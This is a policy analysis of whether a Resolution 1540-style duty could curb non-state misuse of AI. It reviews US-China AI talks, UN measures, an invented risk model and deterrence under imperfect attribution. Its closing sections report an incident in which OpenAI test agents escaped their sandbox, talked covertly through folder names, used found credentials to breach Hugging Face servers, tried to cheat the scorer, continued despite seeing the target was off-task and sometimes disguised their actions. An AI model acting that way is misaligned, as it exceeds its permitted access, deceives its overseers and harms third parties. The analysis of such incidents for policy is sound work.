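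Border controls in neighbouring countries were the most promising of these duties, because the governments there still functioned. Strict checks could have kept out some foreign equipment and chemicals and slowed the programme. But they could not have stopped a group that had laboratories, trained chemists and local raw materials.

Military force ended the programme. American aircraft bombed suspected production sites, American troops captured one of its leading specialists in early 2016, and Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017. Resolution 1540 does not authorise military action. Its committee may visit only by invitation, and in a city held by terrorists no government is in control to invite it.

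The same case gives some support for guarding materials. The Islamic State also seized nearly 40 kilograms of uranium compounds from Mosul's university, which the IAEA judged to be low-grade and no significant risk. The group had money, territory and an evident willingness to kill, but nothing in Mosul could have been made into a nuclear bomb. It could take what was nearby, so what governments keep in places they might lose matters a great deal. Resolution 1540 can help with that only beforehand, while there is still a government to carry it out.

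The Committee's supporters can train officials in the countries around such a territory. UNODA reports that in March 2026 Uganda hosted a course for African officials on preventing illicit transfers of chemicals in fragile and conflict-affected areas. Such training is probably a better use of the supporters' time than sending another letter to the eight countries that have never reported, although some of those countries may be fragile themselves.

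### What would show a preventive effect

The best evidence would come from the would-be attackers. A captured notebook or a confession might show that a group had tried to buy a controlled chemical, failed to get a licence and given up. If the country had passed its licensing law because of Resolution 1540, the case would connect the resolution to a specific failed attempt. Court records could do the same where police arrested a broker under such a law before he delivered anything. A single case would show only that prevention can happen, and some cases would stay secret because intelligence services were involved.

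Researchers could also compare countries that passed their laws in different years. If the resolution works, smugglers should start to avoid a country soon after it introduces controls, while smuggling through similar countries without controls should stay the same. But researchers mostly observe only detected smuggling, and a country that trains its customs officers may report more seizures because the officers catch more of what passes through. Smugglers may also move to a neighboring country, in which case the controls would reduce smuggling through the first country but the cargo would still get through.

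Test purchases avoid the problem of detection, because the testers know how many times they tried. The 2007 licence test could be a model. If investigators had sent false orders to suppliers in twenty countries before those countries' export laws took effect and again three years later, a fall in the number of successful orders would have been good evidence about enforcement. It would not show how many terrorists had been deterred, but it would be more useful evidence than another percentage point in the matrices. Governments may refuse, since a failed test is embarrassing and smugglers could use the results to decide where to buy. The Committee could reduce both risks by publishing only regional totals.

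### What carries over to AI

A universal duty on AI would probably lead more countries to pass laws. Under Resolution 1540, 185 countries have submitted reports, and the finding that countries tend to follow their neighbours suggests that regional organisations can speed up the spread of laws. Progress may still be uneven. More than two decades after the resolution made export controls compulsory, UNODA counts six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as having export-control laws.

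An average also overstates how well a system works when smugglers can choose their route. Suppose nine ports each catch 90% of illegal shipments and a tenth catches 10%. The average is 82%, but a broker who knows the ports will use the tenth and get through nine times out of ten. Raising the other nine to 99% would bring the average to about 90% without reducing his chance of getting through. Non-state actors could evade a similar duty on states to control AI by going through the states with the weakest controls.

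A country with weak export controls matters less when smugglers also have to get past one with stronger controls. If only one country makes a particular pump, its licensing officers have a chance to stop the sale wherever the cargo is going. Advanced chips also have a few suppliers that buyers cannot avoid, but published model weights have none. This is a reason to put the strictest controls on the few suppliers rather than expect the same work from 193 governments. The 2019 dissertation similarly recommends that work on Resolution 1540 start with high-risk countries and their most important duties.

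For AI, the first countries to help would be those that host large data centres but have few officials able to supervise them. A country with no data centres has less to guard, though people there could still use a model running elsewhere. So could a group in territory that no government controls, by reaching a foreign cloud service through a satellite link. The company that owns the machines might be the only party able to refuse the group access.

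Enforcement of an AI duty should be easier to test than enforcement of controls on weapons materials, because inspectors don't have to ship anything across borders. To find out whether a data centre checks its customers, an inspector can invent a company, try to rent chips and record whether anyone asks who owns the company. She can also send a set of prohibited requests to AI services in different countries on the same day. If governments ran such tests before the duty took effect, they would have a baseline, which nobody collected for Resolution 1540 in 2004.

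## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

If a shared fear of small actors can bring AI rivals together, evidence of it should appear in the official talks between the United States and China. The two governments first held talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents reached some understanding on AI at four meetings between November 2024 and November 2026. In May 2026 an American official announced a plan to keep advanced models from non-state actors, which is close to the aim of Resolution 1540. Four months later the two governments set up a dialogue, but neither mentioned non-state actors when describing it.

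### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open talks on AI. They issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts had little in common. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

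Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz). Both governments included this in their own summaries of the meeting, so both clearly accepted it. The agreement required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles and neither had to disclose anything to the other.

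### The protocol announced in Beijing

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two AI superpowers would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek report of the interview, mentions alarm in Washington and elsewhere over the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

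The Greek report says that the two governments had signed a protocol, but Bessent spoke in the future tense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, lists an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef and a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. It mentions neither AI nor a protocol. A document meant to advertise the visit's results would presumably have included a signed protocol, so Bessent was probably describing something the two sides intended to negotiate. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) supports this reading, as it says that the presidents had agreed in May to launch talks.

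Bessent's sentence was still more ambitious than it sounds, because keeping "these models" from non-state actors would require a government to stop companies from publishing the weights of any model as dangerous as Mythos. That would be a large change for China, where most leading developers publish their weights. "Best practices" suggests something much milder, such as security advice to companies. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which he meant.

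### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first round of talks took place on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng, a vice-premier, led the Chinese. According to 聯合新聞網's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, a Taiwanese report, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national-security incidents. Bessent thought it very important for the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the AI discussion had not covered American export controls.

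China's commerce ministry said this first dialogue was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This was convenient because senior officials were already meeting and could add AI to their agenda, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents extended their trade truce that week by only two months. A quarrel about tariffs could interrupt the AI talks, much as the 1540 Committee lost its chair over Iran.

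Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The White House said that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place by November. It also said that they had agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The seventh item on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same content.

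The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI. The name matters little, but the difference shows that one government may announce an agreement that the other's text doesn't contain. This happened again in November over something more important.

Neither side has said what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to call for using it, or what each government would tell the other. An incident could be a terrorist group's theft of a model, a military system that fires by mistake, or a company accidentally losing control of its own agents. Only the theft is a matter for joint policing. Chan's hotline, by contrast, was specifically meant to let a government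 say that it was not behind an attack.

Xi came closest to the aim Bessent had announced in May. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI, and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. "Misuse" covers a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but Washington used the same word in Geneva about China's own conduct, so the word does not commit either side to a view of who is misusing AI.

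The American government also set a limit on the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A duty on every country, monitored by a UN committee, sounds much like what he rejected.

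### Shenzhen

Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In May he had connected best practices with non-state actors, but he did not do so in the reported passages of this speech.

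Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

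China's account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Czech report notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described.

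The two accounts are compatible, since a promise to keep AI under human control could include military AI. But the promise lacks the details that would make it a usable rule. It could mean that a general approves a whole campaign and leaves each strike to software, or that a person must confirm every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Lima understanding was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

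Trump also announced at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was a change of tone from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It came within days of a speech in Shenzhen in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he wants Washington and Beijing to set the limits by themselves.

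Russia joined the United States and China in a separate declaration in Shenzhen. The three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Three of the Security Council's five permanent members could therefore still jointly endorse the old aim of non-proliferation during the war in Ukraine and the deadlock over Iran. They promised only to talk, but the nuclear field also has binding rules, while AI so far has only declarations.

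This sequence fits poorly with the case for joint policing, which holds that rivals should find it easier to act against terrorists than to limit themselves. The presidents have twice reached understandings about their own armed forces, in Lima and apparently in Shenzhen, but have published nothing about terrorists. They most likely agree on whatever demands the least of them. A pledge to keep a human involved requires no new law and reveals no secrets, whereas a duty to police small actors would mean new work for companies, police and customs officers in both countries. If so, the two military understandings are little guide to whether the governments would accept a more demanding duty.

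### Whether the talks depend on an American lead

In his May interview, Bessent also said that the United States could have constructive discussions with China because it was in the lead. He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Each explanation makes the side offering it look stronger. The timing is weak evidence against Bessent's, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's best model on a coding leaderboard in July and the talks still went ahead in September. But the presidents had already agreed to hold them, and one leaderboard is a poor measure of a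 national lead.

If Bessent is right, the talks will last only while China stays behind. The United States keeps it behind partly through chip controls, which it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. China may tolerate that arrangement for a while, but it has little reason to accept it permanently.

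A narrower American lead would also make cooperation more necessary. As Chinese models approach the best American ones, the weights that Chinese companies publish become more useful to criminals and terrorists everywhere, and only Beijing can readily restrict those releases. The talks could end when the United States most needs them if it becomes less willing to talk as the gap closes.

However, China might become more willing to agree if the race gets closer, because a country with models near the frontier has more to lose from theft and less reason to fear that a joint rule will keep it in second place. It is therefore hard to predict whether a closer race would make the two governments more or less likely to cooperate. Bessent's remark is evidence only about the US government, and perhaps only about how he wanted to present the talks to an American audience.

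By November he was saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This has some merit, because a stronger American model can help defenders find flaws first. But an American lead doesn't keep a criminal group from downloading a Chinese model, which was the problem he had proposed in May to solve with China.

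### A comparison with Resolution 1540

The table sets the resolution beside everything the two governments are publicly known to have agreed on AI up to the Shenzhen meeting.

| Element | Resolution 1540 | US-Chinese understandings on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the threat | Non-State actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with the term defined in a footnote | "Risks" and "incidents", both undefined |
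| Binding duty | Yes, on every state, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Empty |
| Domestic law | States must criminalise the conduct and control materials and exports | Empty |
| Reporting | National reports to the 1540 Committee, which publishes matrices if the state consents | A channel for incidents, with no published rule on what to report or when |
| Assistance | The Committee passes requests to voluntary donors | A planned exchange of testing practices between the two; nothing for other countries |
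| Enforcement | No inspections; sanctions need a separate Council decision | Empty |

Three of the table's cells are empty, and the other three contain a plan or an undefined word. The gap in enforcement matters least, since Resolution 1540 has almost nothing there either. The missing duty and the missing domestic laws matter more, because the resolution relies on them to reach a broker or a careless laboratory. Without them, the two governments can use the channel to warn each other about a criminal group, but nothing they have agreed requires the one that receives the warning to investigate.

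Each country does have its own rules. The most relevant are the export controls China drafted in October, which cite the danger of non-state actors attacking critical infrastructure. The aim from May therefore remains in Chinese domestic policy, at least as a stated reason, although neither government mentions it when describing their dialogue. China can weaken or drop its draft at any time, and the United States would have no agreement to invoke.

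The two sides may discuss non-state actors in private and prefer vague public texts. Officials might reasonably avoid telling terrorists which weaknesses worry them. But Resolution 1540 names the threat without revealing anything useful to them, and a similar public sentence on AI would help companies and police in both countries understand what their governments expect.

### What the United Nations has done

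The UN has produced more text on AI than Washington and Beijing have, but none of it obliges states to keep AI from small actors. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. It also adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their capacity in AI, which the United States co-sponsored. That December it adopted another resolution, on AI in the military domain.

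In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both deal only with non-military uses. One of the hardest parts of a joint duty is deciding which AI abilities are dangerous enough to control. The panel could help with this because governments may trust its judgement more than that of an American or Chinese laboratory, but it has no power to make states control those abilities.

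The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, is the closest equivalent for hacking to the criminal-law part of Resolution 1540. Its parties must make it a crime to break into computer systems, with or without AI. China signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect only after 40 states ratify it and then binds only its members, so it has the same weakness that led the Security Council to bypass treaties in 2004.

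The Council itself has mostly held discussions. South Korea convened a high-level debate on AI there in September 2025, where developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. On 31 December, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term, four members issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security, which Slovenia initiated and Denmark, France and Greece supported. In it, they commit to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work and call for the use of AI to comply with international law, but they take no position on how AI should be governed.

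The Stimson Center considers this vagueness useful because it lets interested members monitor AI without first settling whether the Council should govern it, a question that divides UN members. But France is the only permanent member that supported the statement, and a Council resolution on AI would need the other four to support it or abstain.

A veto by the United States, which led the drafting of Resolution 1540 in 2004, currently looks like the biggest obstacle to an equivalent for AI, given what Trump and Kratsios have said. China has favoured the UN as a forum since the Geneva talks, though it has not proposed a binding duty of this kind. That leaves agreements between the two countries, which can bind at most the two of them.

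### A next step that would count

A joint policing arrangement has to make each government act against small actors at home and let the other notice if it doesn't. Further rounds of dialogue would not achieve this, nor would a more detailed pledge about human control of weapons, because such a pledge concerns what states do with their own AI.

The smallest step that would meet it is probably to define "incident". The two governments could agree that the channel covers the theft of a dangerous model's weights and any attempt by a private group to use AI to make a biological weapon or disable critical infrastructure. Each would warn the other within a fixed time, investigate the leads it received and report what it had done. Both would make these acts crimes if they aren't already. None of this would require a list of controlled chips or a Security Council vote.

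Suppose American investigators trace an attack on a water company to a criminal group that rents computers from a provider in China. At present they could use the channel, if someone decided the attack was serious enough, and Beijing could acknowledge the report and do nothing. Under the arrangement above, Chinese police would have to find out who rented the machines and reply by a deadline. They might still protect a group that was useful to their government. But a late or empty reply would then be a breach that Washington could cite, and repeated breaches would be hard to explain away.

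The two countries already do something like this with drugs. According to the item just before AI on China's September list, their police had jointly solved multiple cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. China also added two more ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to its export controls. These chemicals often have lawful uses, and those who misuse them are private traffickers, so the cooperation uses a control list, shared leads and arrests.

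Cooperation on fentanyl is an encouraging precedent, but it differs from AI in two large ways. Washington had put tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in 2025, which gave Beijing a commercial reason to help that it lacks for AI. Arresting someone who sells chemicals to drug gangs also gives the rival power no advantage. An AI case could expose a company's methods or a hacker whom an intelligence service would rather keep.

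The governments will have chances to go further soon. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, another Taiwanese report, puts the next AI dialogue on 27 November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A public text from either meeting that named non-state actors would restore the aim of May. If one country made an arrest using a lead from the other about the misuse of AI, that would be much better evidence of cooperation, because both governments would have had to act.

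## How much of the defender's problem would remain

If joint policing worked much better than its record so far suggests it would, and governments kept nearly all small actors away from dangerous AI, a capability-restricted defender would face fewer attackers but have the same handicap. How safe it would be depends on how much of the danger had come from small actors. A simple model can illustrate this, although every number in it is invented.

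### Two hundred groups and one peer state

Suppose that over ten years 200 hostile groups want to carry out a catastrophic attack with AI. Each has a chance p of obtaining a dangerous model, and any group that gets one has a 1% chance of defeating the defence. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.01p)²⁰⁰. That is about 63% if p is 0.5, and about 10% if joint policing cuts p to 0.05.

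The example also includes a peer state with a 20% chance of a successful attack over the same ten years, independent of the groups. Policing doesn't change this figure.

| Chance over ten years | No policing (p = 0.5) | Joint policing (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one group succeeds | 63% | 10% |
| The peer state succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Any attack succeeds | 71% | 28% |
| Any attack succeeds, if the peer state's chance is only 10% | 67% | 19% |

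Policing the groups takes 43 percentage points off the total risk, while removing the peer state without policing the groups would take off only 8. But after policing, the peer state accounts for most of the remaining risk, and even perfect policing can't bring the total below 20%. Halving the peer state's chance lowers the total by 4 points without policing and by 9 points with it. A government that succeeds against the groups therefore has more reason to seek an understanding with its rival.

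Handicapping the defender raises the 0.01 chance that an armed group succeeds. The risk from groups depends on that chance multiplied by p, so a defence ten times weaker cancels out policing ten times better. If restricting the defender's AI raised each armed group's chance from 0.01 to 0.1, the risk from groups would return to 63% even with p at 0.05.

In an earlier model of this kind, *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) assumed two capable groups that together make 0.6 attempts a year to get a nuclear bomb or its materials. Each attempt had a 5.6% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, which gives a 29% chance of at least one explosion over ten years. Better security at nuclear sites could cut that chance to 14% if it halved the success rate of thefts, made black-market purchases less likely to succeed and discouraged some attempts.

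Bunn didn't claim to know the true risk, and noted that informed estimates of the ten-year risk ranged from 1% to 50%. In his account, some attackers give up when their prospects look poor, but others recruit more people and buy better weapons. So both p and the 0.01 would change as governments improved their policing.

### When failures come together

The model's least realistic assumption is that the groups get hold of AI independently, because one leaked file can reach all of them. Suppose policing holds each group's chance of getting AI on its own at 5%, but there is also a 30% chance that someone leaks or publishes a dangerous model, which then reaches all 200 groups. If that happens, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Averaged over the cases with and without a release, the risk from groups is 33%. Adding the risk from the peer state brings the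 total to 46%, compared with 28% if no release were possible.

Without limits on publishing weights, a leak of this sort is nearly certain, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year. The 87% would then apply to any ability that stays dangerous for longer than that lag, and policing everything else carefully would make little difference.

The defence can also fail against every group at once. Suppose the 0.01 is the chance that the defence has a single flaw which every group's AI can find. The chance that any group succeeds is then only about 1%, but policing hardly changes it, because even at p = 0.05 about ten groups have the model and one is enough. If the flaw exists, policing cuts the number of groups that get through from about 100 to about 10. This would matter for attacks on hospitals, where each extra group does extra damage, but much less for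 a contagious pathogen. A defender that relies on thousands of copies of one AI model seems especially vulnerable to this kind of failure, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

The model also treats all successful attacks as equally bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard national security formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Policing removes 75% of the expected damage if a group's attack would do as much damage as the peer state's, but only about 8% if the state's attack would do 50 times as much. The case for policing is therefore strongest where a small group could do as much harm as a state, probably in biology.

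### What policing leaves

The largest remaining threat is the peer state itself, which joint policing does not restrain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear" kind of dominance, in which a country gains, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy another's critical infrastructure but not its nuclear missiles. A restricted defender could therefore lose its electricity even if its nuclear deterrent still worked.

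A proxy with a state's tools poses the same kind of threat as a peer state. Its sponsor can also protect it from the police, so it belongs with the peer state in the model. Bunn thought governments were very unlikely to give terrorists a nuclear weapon, because investigators could trace it and the retaliation would be overwhelming. This is less reassuring for AI because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, states can hide their role by using commercially available tools. A government could tell its proxy to download a public AI model, leaving investigators no special equipment to trace to the sponsor.

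Groups in weakly governed territory are a smaller threat than a peer state, but a few of them can undo much of the benefit of policing. Suppose 180 of the 200 groups are policed effectively and have a 5% chance of getting a dangerous model, while the other 20 live where the state has little capacity and still have a 50% chance. The risk from groups is then 17%, instead of the 10% it would be if all 200 were policed effectively, and those 20 groups account for more than half of it. In his reply to Chan, Qi warned that even small groups in such places could use AI to cause disproportionate disruption, some of which would spill across borders.

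The last threat on the list is AI agents that attack without being told to, with no hostile group or government behind them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this way in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for one another in folder names on a shared server. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server.

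On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly available online. Over the following weekend, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

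*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 took part in the attack. Some noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. They already had the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR relied on data from OpenAI but took no payment, and OpenAI's own account agrees on the main points.

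For several days nobody knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't realise what that meant. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Joint policing modeled on Resolution 1540 would have done little about this. OpenAI was acting lawfully, nobody stole its weights, and OpenAI was itself the customer using its computers. A clause that makes it a crime to intend an attack doesn't apply when no person intended one. An AI duty would also need to require developers to contain their own agents and quickly report any failure to do so. Such a rule would matter for other developers too, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked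 real systems during testing, according to Axios.

### Deterrence for states, policing for everyone else

Supporters of joint policing can reply that deterrence deals with peer states, and that joint policing was never meant to. A government could lose its cities, its economy and its hold on power, so the threat of retaliation can influence it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence for rival states and on denial for terrorists, and if they are right, the 20% in the model could be much lower.

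"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that tried to gain decisive superiority through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by quietly corrupting a training run or by bombing the datacentre. The paper describes sabotage as relatively easy, which would help a restricted defender, because a missile can destroy a datacentre without advanced AI. If the threat works, it also stops the gap between the defender and its rival from growing without limit.

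But this threat is aimed at a state that tries to build overwhelming AI, while the defender also has to worry about a state that uses the AI it already has. Deterring that state takes an ordinary threat of retaliation, which works only under several conditions. The defender or an ally needs some means of retaliation that the attacker's AI can't disable. The attack also has to be serious enough to make retaliation believable, since no government will start a war over a stolen database, and a careful attacker can keep each operation below that level. The rival's leaders have to control what comes out of their country's laboratories, and in July OpenAI's managers lacked that control over their own company's laboratory. The defender also has to know who attacked it.

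AI threatens that last condition most. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled a defender that faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence of who attacked. The defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one. They found that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less, so the others become more aggressive too.

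Early judgments about whether a state was behind a cyberattack have been wrong in both directions. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, someone broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2016, the theft of files from the Democratic National Committee first looked like the work of a lone Romanian hacker, but American authorities later attributed it to Russian security agencies.

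Supporters of joint policing could make more use of an argument from this research. In the invented model, if at least one attack has succeeded, the chance that the peer state carried one out is 28% without policing and 72% with it. By the logic of Baliga and colleagues, a state with fewer capable small actors to hide behind should become more cautious. Policing and deterrence would then strengthen each other. But a state that plans deniable attacks would see this too, and might prefer to leave some hackers at large.

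Even 72% is a poor basis for retaliation, because it leaves more than a one in four chance of punishing a government that didn't succeed in attacking. Better evidence usually helps, but Baliga and colleagues show that although reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, insisting on too much certainty can weaken it, presumably because a defender that waits for proof seldom acts. They find that a defender that can commit in advance should respond harder to attacks that are easy to attribute, and sometimes more mildly to those that are not. Under that policy, attackers who use AI to hide their origin would have the least to fear.

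The same work casts doubt on a deterrence policy aimed only at the great powers. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. A division of labour that deters great powers and keeps dangerous systems from non-state actors would not cover North Korea, which is neither.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes deter an attack by signalling that it can retaliate, even if it can identify the attacker only imperfectly. Their game has a single attacker, so the defender could not blame another party by mistake. It fits a long contest between two states better than a world with hundreds of possible culprits.

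If the agents in the Hugging Face attack had broken into a Chinese state bank instead, Beijing would have seen a skilled attack coming from American computers for about a week. If it had asked Washington over a hotline whether the United States was responsible, American officials could have said no in good faith, since OpenAI didn't know either. Threatening Washington could not have prevented the attack, because nobody there had decided on it. Governments can still deter carelessness by fining companies or withdrawing their licences, but this is regulation of developers and belongs with policing.

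Deterrence by sabotage could also hinder policing. A hotline works only if each side believes the other's denials. A government that secretly corrupts its rival's training runs has to deny doing so, and if that lie were exposed, the rival would have little reason to believe its next denial about a terrorist group. Open threats with agreed steps of escalation, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would damage trust less than covert operations.

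### Whether policing needs stronger AI

A restricted defender gains little from joint policing if the police need AI as strong as the attackers', but much of the work can be done without an advanced model. Customs officers can open a crate, a DNA synthesis company can refuse an order, and a cloud provider can ask who owns a corporate customer.

AI-driven attacks are harder to investigate because there is so much to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company's staff analysed with AI in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, which was good enough although it lags behind the best closed models. That is encouraging for a defender without access to the most capable systems. Companies could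 also ease the problem with safeguards by giving verified investigators special access.

However, GLM-5.2 did this work after the break-in, and the analysis did not identify the attacker, which required OpenAI's own records. METR's investigators also depended on those records, which were so extensive that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing. Better AI would have helped them, but it would have had little to analyze without OpenAI's files. A joint duty could give investigators a legal right to such files, at least within each country.

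Some other tasks do seem to need AI near the frontier. Testers have to run a new model to find out whether it can design a pathogen, even if their own systems are weaker. Finding software flaws before attackers do is also easier with the best AI available. The defender could leave this work to governments and companies with stronger systems, but one of those governments is the peer state, and relying on it for warnings about everyone else would be uncomfortable.

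The defender could instead let a small group of its own people use stronger AI under close supervision. That would loosen the restriction and so give up some of the protection against losing control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards its models needed. Anyone testing frontier models for the police would run similar experiments and would need much better containment than OpenAI had in July.
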